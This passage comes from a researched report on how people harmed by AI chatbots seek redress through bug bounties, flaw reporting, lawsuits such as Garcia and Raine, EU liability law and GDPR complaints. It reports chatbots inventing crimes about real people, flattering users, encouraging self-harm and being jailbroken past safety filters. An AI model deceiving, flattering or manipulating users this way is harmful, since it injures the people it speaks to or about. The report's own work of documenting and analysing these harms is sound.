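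However, OpenAI's biology bounty weakens the argument that model behaviour doesn't suit a bounty. The company sets a fixed challenge and pays anyone on the programme who defeats it. It could set a similar challenge for bias, for instance by paying anyone who shows that a model ranks otherwise identical job applications differently when the applicant mentions a disability. The test would need a large sample and an agreed threshold, but a developer could check the result.

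### Contests for biased output

Twitter tried something close to this in 2021. People had complained that its photo-cropping software favoured white faces, and the company's own study had found a bias. Twitter published the code and invited people to demonstrate further harms, with a first prize of $3,500. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, showed that making a face look younger, slimmer or lighter-skinned could make the software favour it. Other prizewinners found that the software tended to crop out people with white hair or in wheelchairs and favoured English text over Arabic.

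Twitter had begun showing photographs uncropped before the contest opened, so the entries did not cause that change, though they did reveal new problems.

*Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?* (Kenway, François and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Algorithmic Justice League, examined what people trying to find, disclose and redress harm from algorithms could learn from cybersecurity. A bounty is badly suited to redress because it pays whoever finds the fault. Someone the software has already harmed receives nothing unless they also enter the contest and win.

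A larger exercise took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people tested OLMo, an open-weight language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Participants could look for any kind of flaw, but to win money they had to show that the model's public documentation needed to change. A panel from the institute's safety programme judged the reports.

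This criterion dealt with the objection that nobody can patch a hallucination. The institute could reward a well-supported report by correcting its description of the model's abilities and dangers, without retraining the model. The correction could help a deployer choose a model, but it would do little for the people on whom a deployer used the unchanged model. McGregor and colleagues drew lessons about how to design reports and staff the team that judges them, since an open-ended programme needs people who can assess claims about bias as well as security.

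None of the four developers now lists biased answers among the faults it routinely pays for. The closest replacements are OpenAI's clause for case-by-case decisions and Microsoft's fairness category, which is unpaid. Among deployers, Piao and colleagues found that the travel company Skyscanner gives bounty hunters a sample query for testing its AI for bias.

### The case for wider programmes

Sean McGregor, the first author of the OLMo paper, and Rumman Chowdhury, who led the Twitter team behind the cropping contest, were among 34 people who proposed a broader system in 2025. In *Position*, the group (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers' own staff and contractors cannot find enough of the flaws in general-purpose models. Outsiders often keep quiet about the flaws they find or tell only one of the companies affected. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*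 (2025) describes the usual alternatives as a private email that may vanish or public shaming on social media.

The first proposal is a standard flaw report that lists the system, the policy the flaw violates, when the flaw appeared and how to reproduce it. For flaws in a model's answers, Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, recommend adding how often the bad output appears. Suppose a tester has a model summarize the same invented tenant's references 200 times, and 12 of the summaries contain a false claim of missed rent. The observed rate is 6%, though with 200 runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. Although no single summary is certain to contain the error, a developer can repeat the test after changing the model and compare the rates.

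Second, they want developers to run disclosure programmes that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. The programmes should let people report anonymously and stay in touch while the developer works on the flaw. Longpre and Appel consider an email address inadequate for this, but that is what Anthropic's bounty policy offers for reporting problems with Claude's answers.

These programmes should include a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith. Many developers' terms forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection and, read broadly, could make ordinary testing a breach of contract. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that an earlier study of seven leading developers found that none fully protected outside researchers.

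The third proposal is a coordination centre for flaws that affect several developers. It would pass each report to everyone who might need to act, including app makers and the companies that host models, and publish the flaw after a delay. This could help the patient with the false note, because the centre rather than the patient would trace the fault from the clinic's software to the underlying model.

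Developers have adopted parts of this programme, though it is unclear whether the paper influenced them. OpenAI's safety bounty goes beyond security, as the paper recommended. Microsoft accepts content reports through the same portal as security reports, but without payment. Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies, but it asks them not to tell any third party about a flaw in its own systems until it confirms in writing, which could delay a warning to others. The FLARE-AI tool offers a standard form and suggests recipients, but it is not a centre with staff who follow up.

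Progress on safe harbours is similarly uneven. In January 2026 HackerOne introduced one for AI research. It covers testing for unintended outputs and for ways past safety measures, according to HackerOne's guide for companies. Companies that adopt it also promise to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised research, CyberScoop reported.

Anthropic's bounty has a safe harbour for people who look for vulnerabilities under its policy. Since that policy excludes Claude's answers, a researcher who tests Claude for bias cannot be sure that the safe harbour applies. The record of an older disclosure programme, which Anthropic closed in May (Anthropic, 2026), showed that the company had adopted HackerOne's safe harbour for security research. The field for HackerOne's AI version was blank, which does not prove that Anthropic had rejected it.

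### Do the reports lead to repairs?

The best evidence concerns security. Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest 2026* (2026) reports that outside researchers at a live event in 2026 helped find and fix more than 80 serious faults in the company's cloud and AI products, and that the company awarded $2.3 million. Microsoft does not separate the AI faults from the cloud faults, so the number fixed in AI products could be much smaller.

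Other companies mostly publish what they have paid, which shows that they accepted reports but not that they fixed anything. OpenAI had rewarded 209 reports through its security bounty by March 2025 and 417 a year later. Days after opening its safety bounty, OpenAI had paid two rewards averaging $500, according to Digit.fyi. Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products by October 2025. For comparison, ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reports that Microsoft paid 562 researchers over $20 million in a single year across all its products.

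There is much less evidence that companies fix problems in a model's answers. Microsoft's *Acknowledgements* page for AI safety, which credits people whose reports led to a fix, listed only one person in February 2025. Piao and colleagues also cite researchers who told several companies about the same weakness in their language software. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies had not fixed the weakness at the time.

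Bounties tend to change the product rather than the model, even when they concern the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that could get past a set of filters around Claude, which block help with weapons of mass destruction. A successful report would give Anthropic a reason to improve the filters, but Claude itself could stay the same.

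Outsiders can rarely check these repairs. A researcher bound by a non-disclosure agreement cannot publish the flaw for others to test, and there are good reasons for secrecy if the flaw could help someone make a biological weapon. Those reasons do not apply to a model that misjudges disabled job applicants, so a developer could publish the test and the results before and after the repair, as the auditors did in the Gender Shades re-test.

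### Testers and the people harmed

Bug bounty participants need to know how to test software and describe a problem so that an engineer can reproduce it. They don't need a job in security, as Microsoft's 2026 event attracted people from more than 20 countries, from high school students to professors. Someone who has just lost a flat because of a false summary is unlikely to have the time or training to take part.

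Skilled testers can act on behalf of affected people, as the adults who tested Kumma, a talking teddy bear, did for children. Testers can also repeat an experiment hundreds of times to show that an error is not a fluke, which one affected person usually cannot do.

Bug bounties work best if testers know what to look for, as Joy Buolamwini did from her own trouble with face detection. A tester without that experience may not think to look for such a problem, and has little reason to pursue it if the programme pays only for security faults. Developers could pay patients' groups or disability organisations to suggest harms for testers to investigate.

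Testers also need access to the product. Anyone could buy Kumma, but a clinic's AI scribe or a benefits agency's software is usually available only to the organisation that uses it. Microsoft's Copilot bounty covers products tested with a personal account. Anthropic's rules forbid researchers from deliberately looking at other people's communications, which protects privacy but means that a tester could not examine the landlord's conversation about the tenant. The tester could recreate the error with invented references and perhaps earn a reward, but that would not get the tenant the flat.

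## Can affected people sue the developer, and what have lawsuits changed?

A lawsuit is harder for a developer to ignore than an email, because a company that fails to respond can lose by default. A court can also order it to hand over evidence. Claimants do not have to be customers. Jane Doe, for example, sued OpenAI over the ChatGPT user she says stalked her. But the harm must fit a recognised legal claim, and the usual remedy is money, which does not change the model.

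### What a claimant must prove

Most American suits over harmful chatbot answers rely on negligence, product liability or defamation. These claims fall mainly under state law, so the details vary by state.

| Claim | What the developer did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Owed the claimant a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care | The failure caused an injury |
| Product liability | Supplied a product with a defect in its design, manufacture or warnings | The defect caused an injury |
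| Defamation | Communicated a false statement of fact about the claimant to someone else, at least carelessly | The statement damaged the claimant, unless the law presumes damage |

Strict product liability does not require the claimant to prove carelessness. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a University of Minnesota law journal article.

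To prove causation, a claimant usually has to show that the harm would not have happened without the developer's fault, and that the two are linked closely enough for the law to hold the developer responsible. This is difficult after a suicide, which may have several causes.

American courts rarely award damages for purely financial loss under negligence or product liability. Someone wrongly denied a benefit by software would normally have to challenge the agency's decision instead, and the developer might never hear about it.

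### Is a chatbot a product?

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind it, Character Technologies, as well as its two founders and Google. In 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, go ahead. At that stage a judge must assume that the allegations are true, so Conway decided only whether they would amount to valid claims if Garcia proved them.

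The defendants argued that the app was a service, to which strict product liability does not apply. Courts also generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products. Conway separated the content of the conversations from the design of the app, and allowed product liability claims about the design. Garcia had complained that the app didn't check users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms, offered no way to exclude indecent content and lacked a reporting mechanism. The absence of a complaints channel can therefore form part of a claim for defective design.

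The distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot because a character's human mannerisms consist largely of words, so a developer can argue that any harm came from what the words meant. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a software-based service in its own cases. Most of those cases are in California, where Conway's ruling is not binding.

On negligence, Conway found that Garcia had alleged a duty of care, because the defendants had released an app that created a foreseeable risk they could control. She also let Garcia argue that the company should have warned parents, but dismissed the claim that it had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

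### Free speech and platform immunity

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole case because users have a right to receive the chatbots' output. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together express anything.

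The case page for *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* by FIRE, an American free-speech group, describes the judge's analysis as cursory and notes that courts have blocked similar claims against other media for decades. The criticism has some force, because readers may value a chatbot's answer on a political question the way they value a newspaper article, and a developer that fears damages may suppress lawful answers. A claim about a missing age check is easier to defend, since a court can decide it without judging the ideas the chatbot expresses.

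The same defence has since come up in other courts. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow is contesting it in her lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which she says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan.

Another possible defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online platforms from liability for content their users create. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) described its application to generative AI as undecided, and National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) still treated it as an open question. A developer could argue that its model only rearranges what other people have written, but a plaintiff could reply that none of those people wrote the sentence that caused the harm.

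### Suing the company behind the app

The claims against Google matter to anyone who encounters a model through another company's product, because Google did not run Character.AI. The app's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, built the chatbot model LaMDA at Google before leaving in November 2021. Google later supplied their company with cloud computing, and in August 2024 it rehired them as part of a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model.

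Garcia argued that Google had made a component of the app. Florida law holds a component maker liable in two situations:

- The component is itself defective and causes the harm.
- The maker takes a substantial part in building the component into the product, and this makes the product defective and causes the harm.

Conway let the claim against Google continue because Garcia alleged that the underlying model was invented and first built at Google, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised computing. Conway wrote that using technology similar to what Google had published would not by itself make Google a supplier.

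Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted wrongdoing. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help in committing it. To show knowledge, Garcia relied on internal Google research into LaMDA's dangers. Routine business services do not count as substantial help, but Conway considered Google's cloud services tailored to Character.AI's needs.

Google replied that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it, according to The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025). In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, one of Garcia's lawyers called it "historic" that a component maker could be liable for supplying an app's digital infrastructure.

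Most deployers have a much looser relationship with their developer. A toymaker that signs up online receives the same service as thousands of other customers. Nabla built its transcription tool from a free download of Whisper, apparently without OpenAI's help. A patient injured because the tool invented a sentence could still argue that Whisper itself was defective, but would have trouble showing that OpenAI took part in building the tool.

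### False statements about people who never used the model

Mark Walters, an American radio host, lost the best-known defamation case against a developer. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT's summary included a claim that Walters, who had no part in the suit, had embezzled the group's money. Riehl soon found that the claim was false and never published it.

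Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, without a trial. She gave three reasons, each sufficient to defeat the claim:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the text as fact. ChatGPT had displayed warnings about errors, and Riehl did not believe the accusation.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. The company had worked to reduce errors and warned users about them. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove that it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, and he had no evidence of this.
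- Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage, and he did not qualify for other kinds of damages.

The tenant whose landlord received a false summary of a reference would have a stronger case on the first and last points, because the landlord believed the summary and the tenant lost a flat. As a private individual, the tenant would have to prove only carelessness. But the tenant could still lose under Cason's reasoning on fault, because any large developer can point to warnings and research on reducing errors.

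An earlier complaint could help here, because a developer that had already been told its chatbot was repeating a particular false claim would find it harder to argue that doing nothing was reasonable. A report may therefore be worth sending and keeping even if it receives no reply.

The campaign group Campact, another outsider, got a faster result under German law. In September 2025, before any trial, the Hamburg Regional Court ordered xAI to stop Grok from repeating a false statement that Campact received taxpayers' money. The order covered only that claim, and xAI could be fined up to €250,000 for each breach.

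Robby Starbuck, a conservative American activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Meta settled in August and agreed to make him an adviser on political bias in its AI. His case may not be typical, since few people defamed by a chatbot have his large online following. It also raises a question of fairness, because a private settlement gave one man with strong political views a say in answers that millions of people receive.

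### Contracts, evidence and other people's choices

OpenAI's terms require American users to take most disputes to private arbitration instead of court, unless they opt out soon after signing up. The terms also bar users from bringing class actions. Here non-users may be better off, because they have not agreed to these terms. Children often have a right to cancel their contracts, though developers may contest it. Character.AI asked a Texas court to send one family's case to arbitration, arguing that their son had accepted its terms.

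The evidence is often on the developer's servers. Adam Raine's parents could read his conversations on his phone, but Doe needed a court order to see her former boyfriend's. A claimant must have enough facts to file a credible complaint before a court will order the developer to disclose anything. The tenant doesn't know that the landlord's conversation exists, and so can't file one.

Disclosure can also be painful for claimants. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of people who attended their son's memorial. OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it seeks only information relevant to the allegations.

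Developers can argue that someone else's conduct caused the harm. In the Florida State case, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Robert Tauler, a lawyer not involved in Doe's case, told the Daily Journal (2026) that the causation in that case was "very attenuated".

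A developer can make the same argument when another organization deployed its model. OpenAI could say that a clinic used Whisper against its advice and that a doctor should have caught the false sentence. The doctor's mistake would not necessarily free OpenAI from liability, since busy doctors predictably miss errors in long notes. But the patient might have to sue the clinic, Nabla and OpenAI together to keep any of them from blaming one that wasn't sued.

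A California law known as AB 316, in effect from January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation and argue that others were at fault.

### What changes in Europe on 9 December

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software as a product, whether people download it or use it over the internet, so EU courts won't have to decide that question themselves, as Conway did. The directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it may cover an older model if its developer substantially modifies it after that date.

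A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not show that anyone was careless. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

- **Component makers.** The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product, if the component made the product defective. The injured person can claim the full amount from either.
- **Disclosure.** A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
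- **Technical complexity.** Courts can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant may rebut the presumption.
- **Contracts.** Companies cannot use their terms to exclude this liability.

A patient injured because Nabla's tool invented a sentence could therefore claim against Nabla as the manufacturer, and Nabla would have to disclose evidence about the tool. A claim against OpenAI would be less certain, because the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A court would have to decide whether OpenAI's free release of Whisper qualifies. If it does, Nabla alone would be liable for harm caused by Whisper.

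The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. It does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss on their own, so it leaves out the tenant and the disabled people who were refused benefits by software.

Developers may also argue that a chatbot's answer is information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product just because it had printed dangerous health advice. A chatbot differs from a newspaper column because its designers can test and retrain the software that generates the advice, but courts have not yet decided whether that difference is enough to defeat the developers' argument.

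Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published its draft in September 2025. If a country misses the deadline, people there generally cannot rely on the directive itself in a suit against a private company, although judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

The European Commission had proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have applied to fault-based claims, including some over discrimination. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in certain cases, presumed that a company's fault had led to the system's output. These powers would have helped a job applicant rejected by biased software. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

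### The Character.AI cases

The company behind Character.AI made several changes while defending itself in court. It trains its own model, so it is both developer and deployer.

| Date | Event | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer dies | |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues, and the company announces pop-ups with a suicide helpline, clearer notices that characters are not real and reminders after an hour of use | Product change |
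| December 2024 | Families in Texas sue, and the company announces a separate, more cautious model for teenagers | Model change for teenagers |
| May 2025 | Conway allows most of Garcia's case to proceed | |
| October 2025 | The company announces that under-18s will lose open-ended chat by 25 November | Product change |
| January 2026 | The company, its founders and Google agree to settle with Garcia and other families | Terms not published |

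A company spokesperson pointed to the safety updates after Conway's ruling, according to Futurism. The timing of the updates suggests that the first suits mattered, since the company announced each early set within days of a filing. But the company would have needed longer than that to build a separate model, so it must have started that work before the Texas families sued.

The lawsuits are a weaker explanation for the ban on open-ended chat, which came five months after Conway's ruling. By then the company also faced pressure from outside the courts. Garcia (2025) had testified to the US Senate in September, and California had passed a law on companion chatbots in October. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. Garcia had helped bring about some of that attention, so her suit may still have contributed indirectly.

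California's law, SB 243, requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for handling users' suicidal thoughts. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation and ask a court to order changes. This gives families a clearer claim than the ones Garcia had to base on older law, though developers may dispute whether a general chatbot counts as a companion.

Garcia's settlement ended the case before a jury could decide whether the app had caused her son's death, and before a higher court could review Conway's ruling on Google's liability.

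### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT in September 2024 to help with schoolwork, according to Tyson & Mendes, a law firm. He died in April 2025. His parents' complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but that no one intervened. Arshad (2025) reports in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* that the complaint also alleges OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market.

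The Raines sued on 26 August 2025. The same day, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards could weaken over a long conversation. ChatGPT might refer someone to a helpline at first but give a harmful answer many messages later. OpenAI promised parental controls and released them on 29 September. On 3 October it updated the default model to respond better to people in distress, as its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) records.

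OpenAI denied liability in November. It argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and worked around its safety filters, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

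The Raines had asked for specific changes as well as damages. OpenAI has since introduced versions of some of them.

| What the Raines asked the court to order | What OpenAI had introduced by August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Age verification for every user | Software that estimates age and places apparent under-18s in a teen version |
| Parental consent and parental controls | Optional controls for parents and teenagers who have linked their accounts |
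| Alerts to parents about suicidal thoughts | Alerts for linked accounts after staff see signs of acute distress |
| Automatic end to conversations about suicide methods | Further training to refuse harmful requests and guide people towards help |
| Quarterly audits by an independent monitor | Test results that OpenAI publishes itself |

The parental controls worked only if a teenager accepted an invitation to link accounts, and the teenager could later unlink them, although OpenAI would tell the parent. ChatGPT for Teens, whose launch Ortutay (2026) covers in *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*, applies stronger protections by default to anyone the software estimates to be under 18 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, parents cannot read the chats, and OpenAI does not guarantee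 that every answer will be appropriate.

The October update changed the model itself. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians compared answers to 630 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm and found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. In a separate automated test, 91% of the new model's answers met OpenAI's standards, compared with 77% for the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI also estimated that the new model remained over 95% reliable in long conversations, where the company had admitted a weakness.

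OpenAI wrote the standards, chose the conversations and published the results, so outsiders have to trust OpenAI for much of this. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about which answers were desirable. Small failure rates also affect many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which would be about 1.35 million of the 900 million weekly users it reported in February 2026.

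It is unclear how much of this the lawsuit caused. OpenAI maintains in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that the work was "already underway". It had also promised better mental-health tests when it launched GPT-5, before the Raines sued. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), the company credits advice from the attorneys general of California and Delaware and from the campaign group Common Sense Media. Bad publicity over GPT-4o's flattery had given it another reason to act.

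There is better evidence that the suit, or the news coverage around it, affected the timing. In its August post, OpenAI said it had planned to wait until after its next major update to say more, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had changed its mind. It then publicly committed to delivering parental controls within a month. Without the suit, parents might have waited longer for them.

Later changes have even more possible causes. In July 2026, five months after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI extended its alerts to tell parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. TechRepublic notes that ChatGPT for Teens launched in the same month that a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers.

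### What courts have ordered and settlements have required

No court ordered the changes at Character.AI and OpenAI described above. OpenAI could reverse its changes unless a law, a settlement or a later judgment prevents it. The table lists both companies' changes alongside changes that a court or a contract can enforce.

| Case | What the company must do or did | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Doe v. OpenAI | Keep one user's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May 2026 and hand over his chats | Court order |
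| Cameo v. OpenAI | Stop using the name "cameo" for a feature of its video generator while the case continues | Court order |
| Copyright cases against OpenAI | Preserve ChatGPT conversations as evidence | Court order |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Pay $1.5 billion and destroy pirated books | Settlement |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Consult the claimant about political bias | Settlement |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Add helpline messages and restrict teenagers' chats | Voluntary, during the suit |
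| Raine v. OpenAI | Add parental controls and retrain the model | Voluntary, during the suit |

The order in Doe's case only extended a suspension that OpenAI had already imposed. OpenAI objected that the order might violate the user's right to free speech, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026). Eugene Volokh, the law professor who wrote the post, shared the concern because the user was not a party to the case and the judge had not heard from him. Although OpenAI is free to ban a customer, a court-ordered ban restricts a person's access to information.

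Doe also wants changes that would affect every user. She has asked the court to stop ChatGPT from providing therapy and from producing psychological analyses like those her former boyfriend sent to her family, Bloomberg Government reports. Such an order would protect people who have never used ChatGPT, but it would need careful limits, since a blanket ban on therapy could deprive other users of help they value.

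Businesses can get a court order more easily when the remedy is simple. Cameo, which sells personalised celebrity videos, persuaded a federal judge that OpenAI had probably infringed its trademark, and OpenAI could comply by renaming a feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026). A separate order to preserve evidence affected users who had no part in the underlying dispute. It required OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT outputs, including those that users wanted to delete, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

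In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs, and ordered the company to stop storing the lyrics in its models or reproducing them. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had brought the case. A filter could stop ChatGPT from reproducing the lyrics, but removing them from the models might require retraining. OpenAI could still appeal.

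*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows that even a very large payment may change a model very little. Authors sued Anthropic for copying their books to train Claude. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was lawful "fair use", but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library of pirated copies. The company later agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books and to destroy the pirated files.

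The settlement did not require Anthropic to retrain Claude or change its answers, and no public evidence shows that Claude behaved differently as a result. This fits Alsup's ruling, which left a dispute over how the company had obtained the books. The cost may persuade developers to buy books for future models. For someone harmed by a model's answers, though, the size of a settlement matters less than whether it includes a promise to change the model and a way to check that the promise was kept.

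### The growing docket

Private suits over ChatGPT have multiplied since Raine. In February 2026 a California court brought twelve of them together before one judge in San Francisco. The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) covers Raine and a suit by First County Bank, executor of the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases in the motion that led to the order concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

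Putting the cases together saves families from fighting separately over the same documents and legal questions, but it does not prevent similar suits elsewhere. In April a federal judge refused to halt a related case over a murder-suicide because he doubted that the state cases would resolve every issue in it, according to the Daily Journal (2026).

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts five new private complaints on 13 and 14 October, alongside suits by eight state attorneys general. A mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data. The other four private suits, filed in San Francisco, allege harm from ChatGPT.

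Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the claimants, describes three of those four. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness, allege that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT persuaded him that life was suffering. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis, from which they are recovering. OpenAI has urged people to reserve judgment in such cases because early filings often leave out facts.

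Later in October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over a schedule that ChatGPT had allegedly designed for reducing her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. This claim is closer to an everyday wrong answer than the cases about emotional dependence are, but it still involves a death. Lawyers in injury cases commonly take a share of the damages instead of charging by the hour, so they have little reason to accept a client who lost a few hundred dollars or spent a week correcting a false record.

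On 12 November, the American consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a suit with a much broader aim. They are asking a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the dangers of AI.

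Those laws allow a court to prohibit a practice, so the nonprofits could win an order directly against the developers without tracing a particular injury to a particular answer. But private claimants must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. The nonprofits may argue that they had to divert staff and funds to deal with the dangers, an argument California's Supreme Court has accepted in some other cases. They would also have to persuade a judge that a court, rather than the legislature, should decide whether companies may build more capable models.

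## Can a complaint to a regulator force a change?

A regulator can demand documents from a company, fine it or order it to stop doing something. People can usually complain without a lawyer or proof of financial loss, but the regulator decides whether to take up the case and what to ask for. In Europe, data protection authorities deal with false statements about people, and the European Commission enforces the AI Act against the developers of general-purpose models. In the United States, state attorneys general can sue companies that mislead consumers.

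### A murder that never happened

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, of Trondheim, Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to Fortune (2025), ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it included real details of his life.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also applies in Norway and requires companies to keep personal data accurate. People can ask a company to correct or erase data about them, and the company normally has a month to answer. This right extends to people who aren't customers, and few other channels entitle them to an answer. If they are unsatisfied, they can complain to a national authority free of charge, or have a non-profit group do it for them. The authority must report on the progress or outcome of the complaint within three months, and complainants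 can go to court if it doesn't.

Holmen complained to the Norwegian authority through noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, which accused OpenAI of breaching the accuracy rule (noyb, 2025). Dawn reported that the group wanted the authority to make OpenAI delete the defamatory output and change its model by fine-tuning it.

ChatGPT had stopped producing the story by the time noyb filed the complaint, so the complaint did not cause the improvement. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, noyb linked the improvement to an update that let ChatGPT search the web when someone asked about a person. Holmen and noyb still feared that the false information remained in the model.

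In 2024 noyb had complained about a smaller error, a wrong date of birth. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

### Why one fact is hard to correct

A bank can correct a customer's date of birth by editing the customer's record, but a language model has no such record. Training adjusts billions of parameters until the model is good at predicting the next word, and each parameter can affect answers on many unrelated subjects. When someone asks about Holmen, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word, picks one and repeats. It may have put the murder story together from a few facts about him and the usual wording of crime reports, without the story appearing in its training data.

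If so, deleting documents from the training data would not remove the story. It might make the problem worse, because a model trained on less information about Holmen would have more details to make up.

Fine-tuning on correct statements can make a false answer less likely, but ruling it out completely is hard. If the error still appears in one answer in 1,000 and 50 people look up the same person, the chance that at least one of them sees it is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. The correction may also fail for some questions. A model that no longer generates the claim that Holmen committed murder might still include his name when someone asks for Norwegian fathers who killed their children.

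Researchers have developed ways to edit a single fact in a model by finding and altering the parameters most involved in recalling it. These edits can fail to update facts that follow from the corrected one, or wrongly change related ones. A developer would also have to recheck every correction whenever it released a new model.

A name filter is much easier to implement. The software checks the answer as the model generates it and cuts it off if a listed name appears. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer at certain names, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had falsely described as having gone to prison for bribery. It also stopped at "David Mayer", a name OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake. The filter blocks the false claim, but it also blocks true statements and affects everyone else with the same name. It has no effect in products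 that use the model without the filter.

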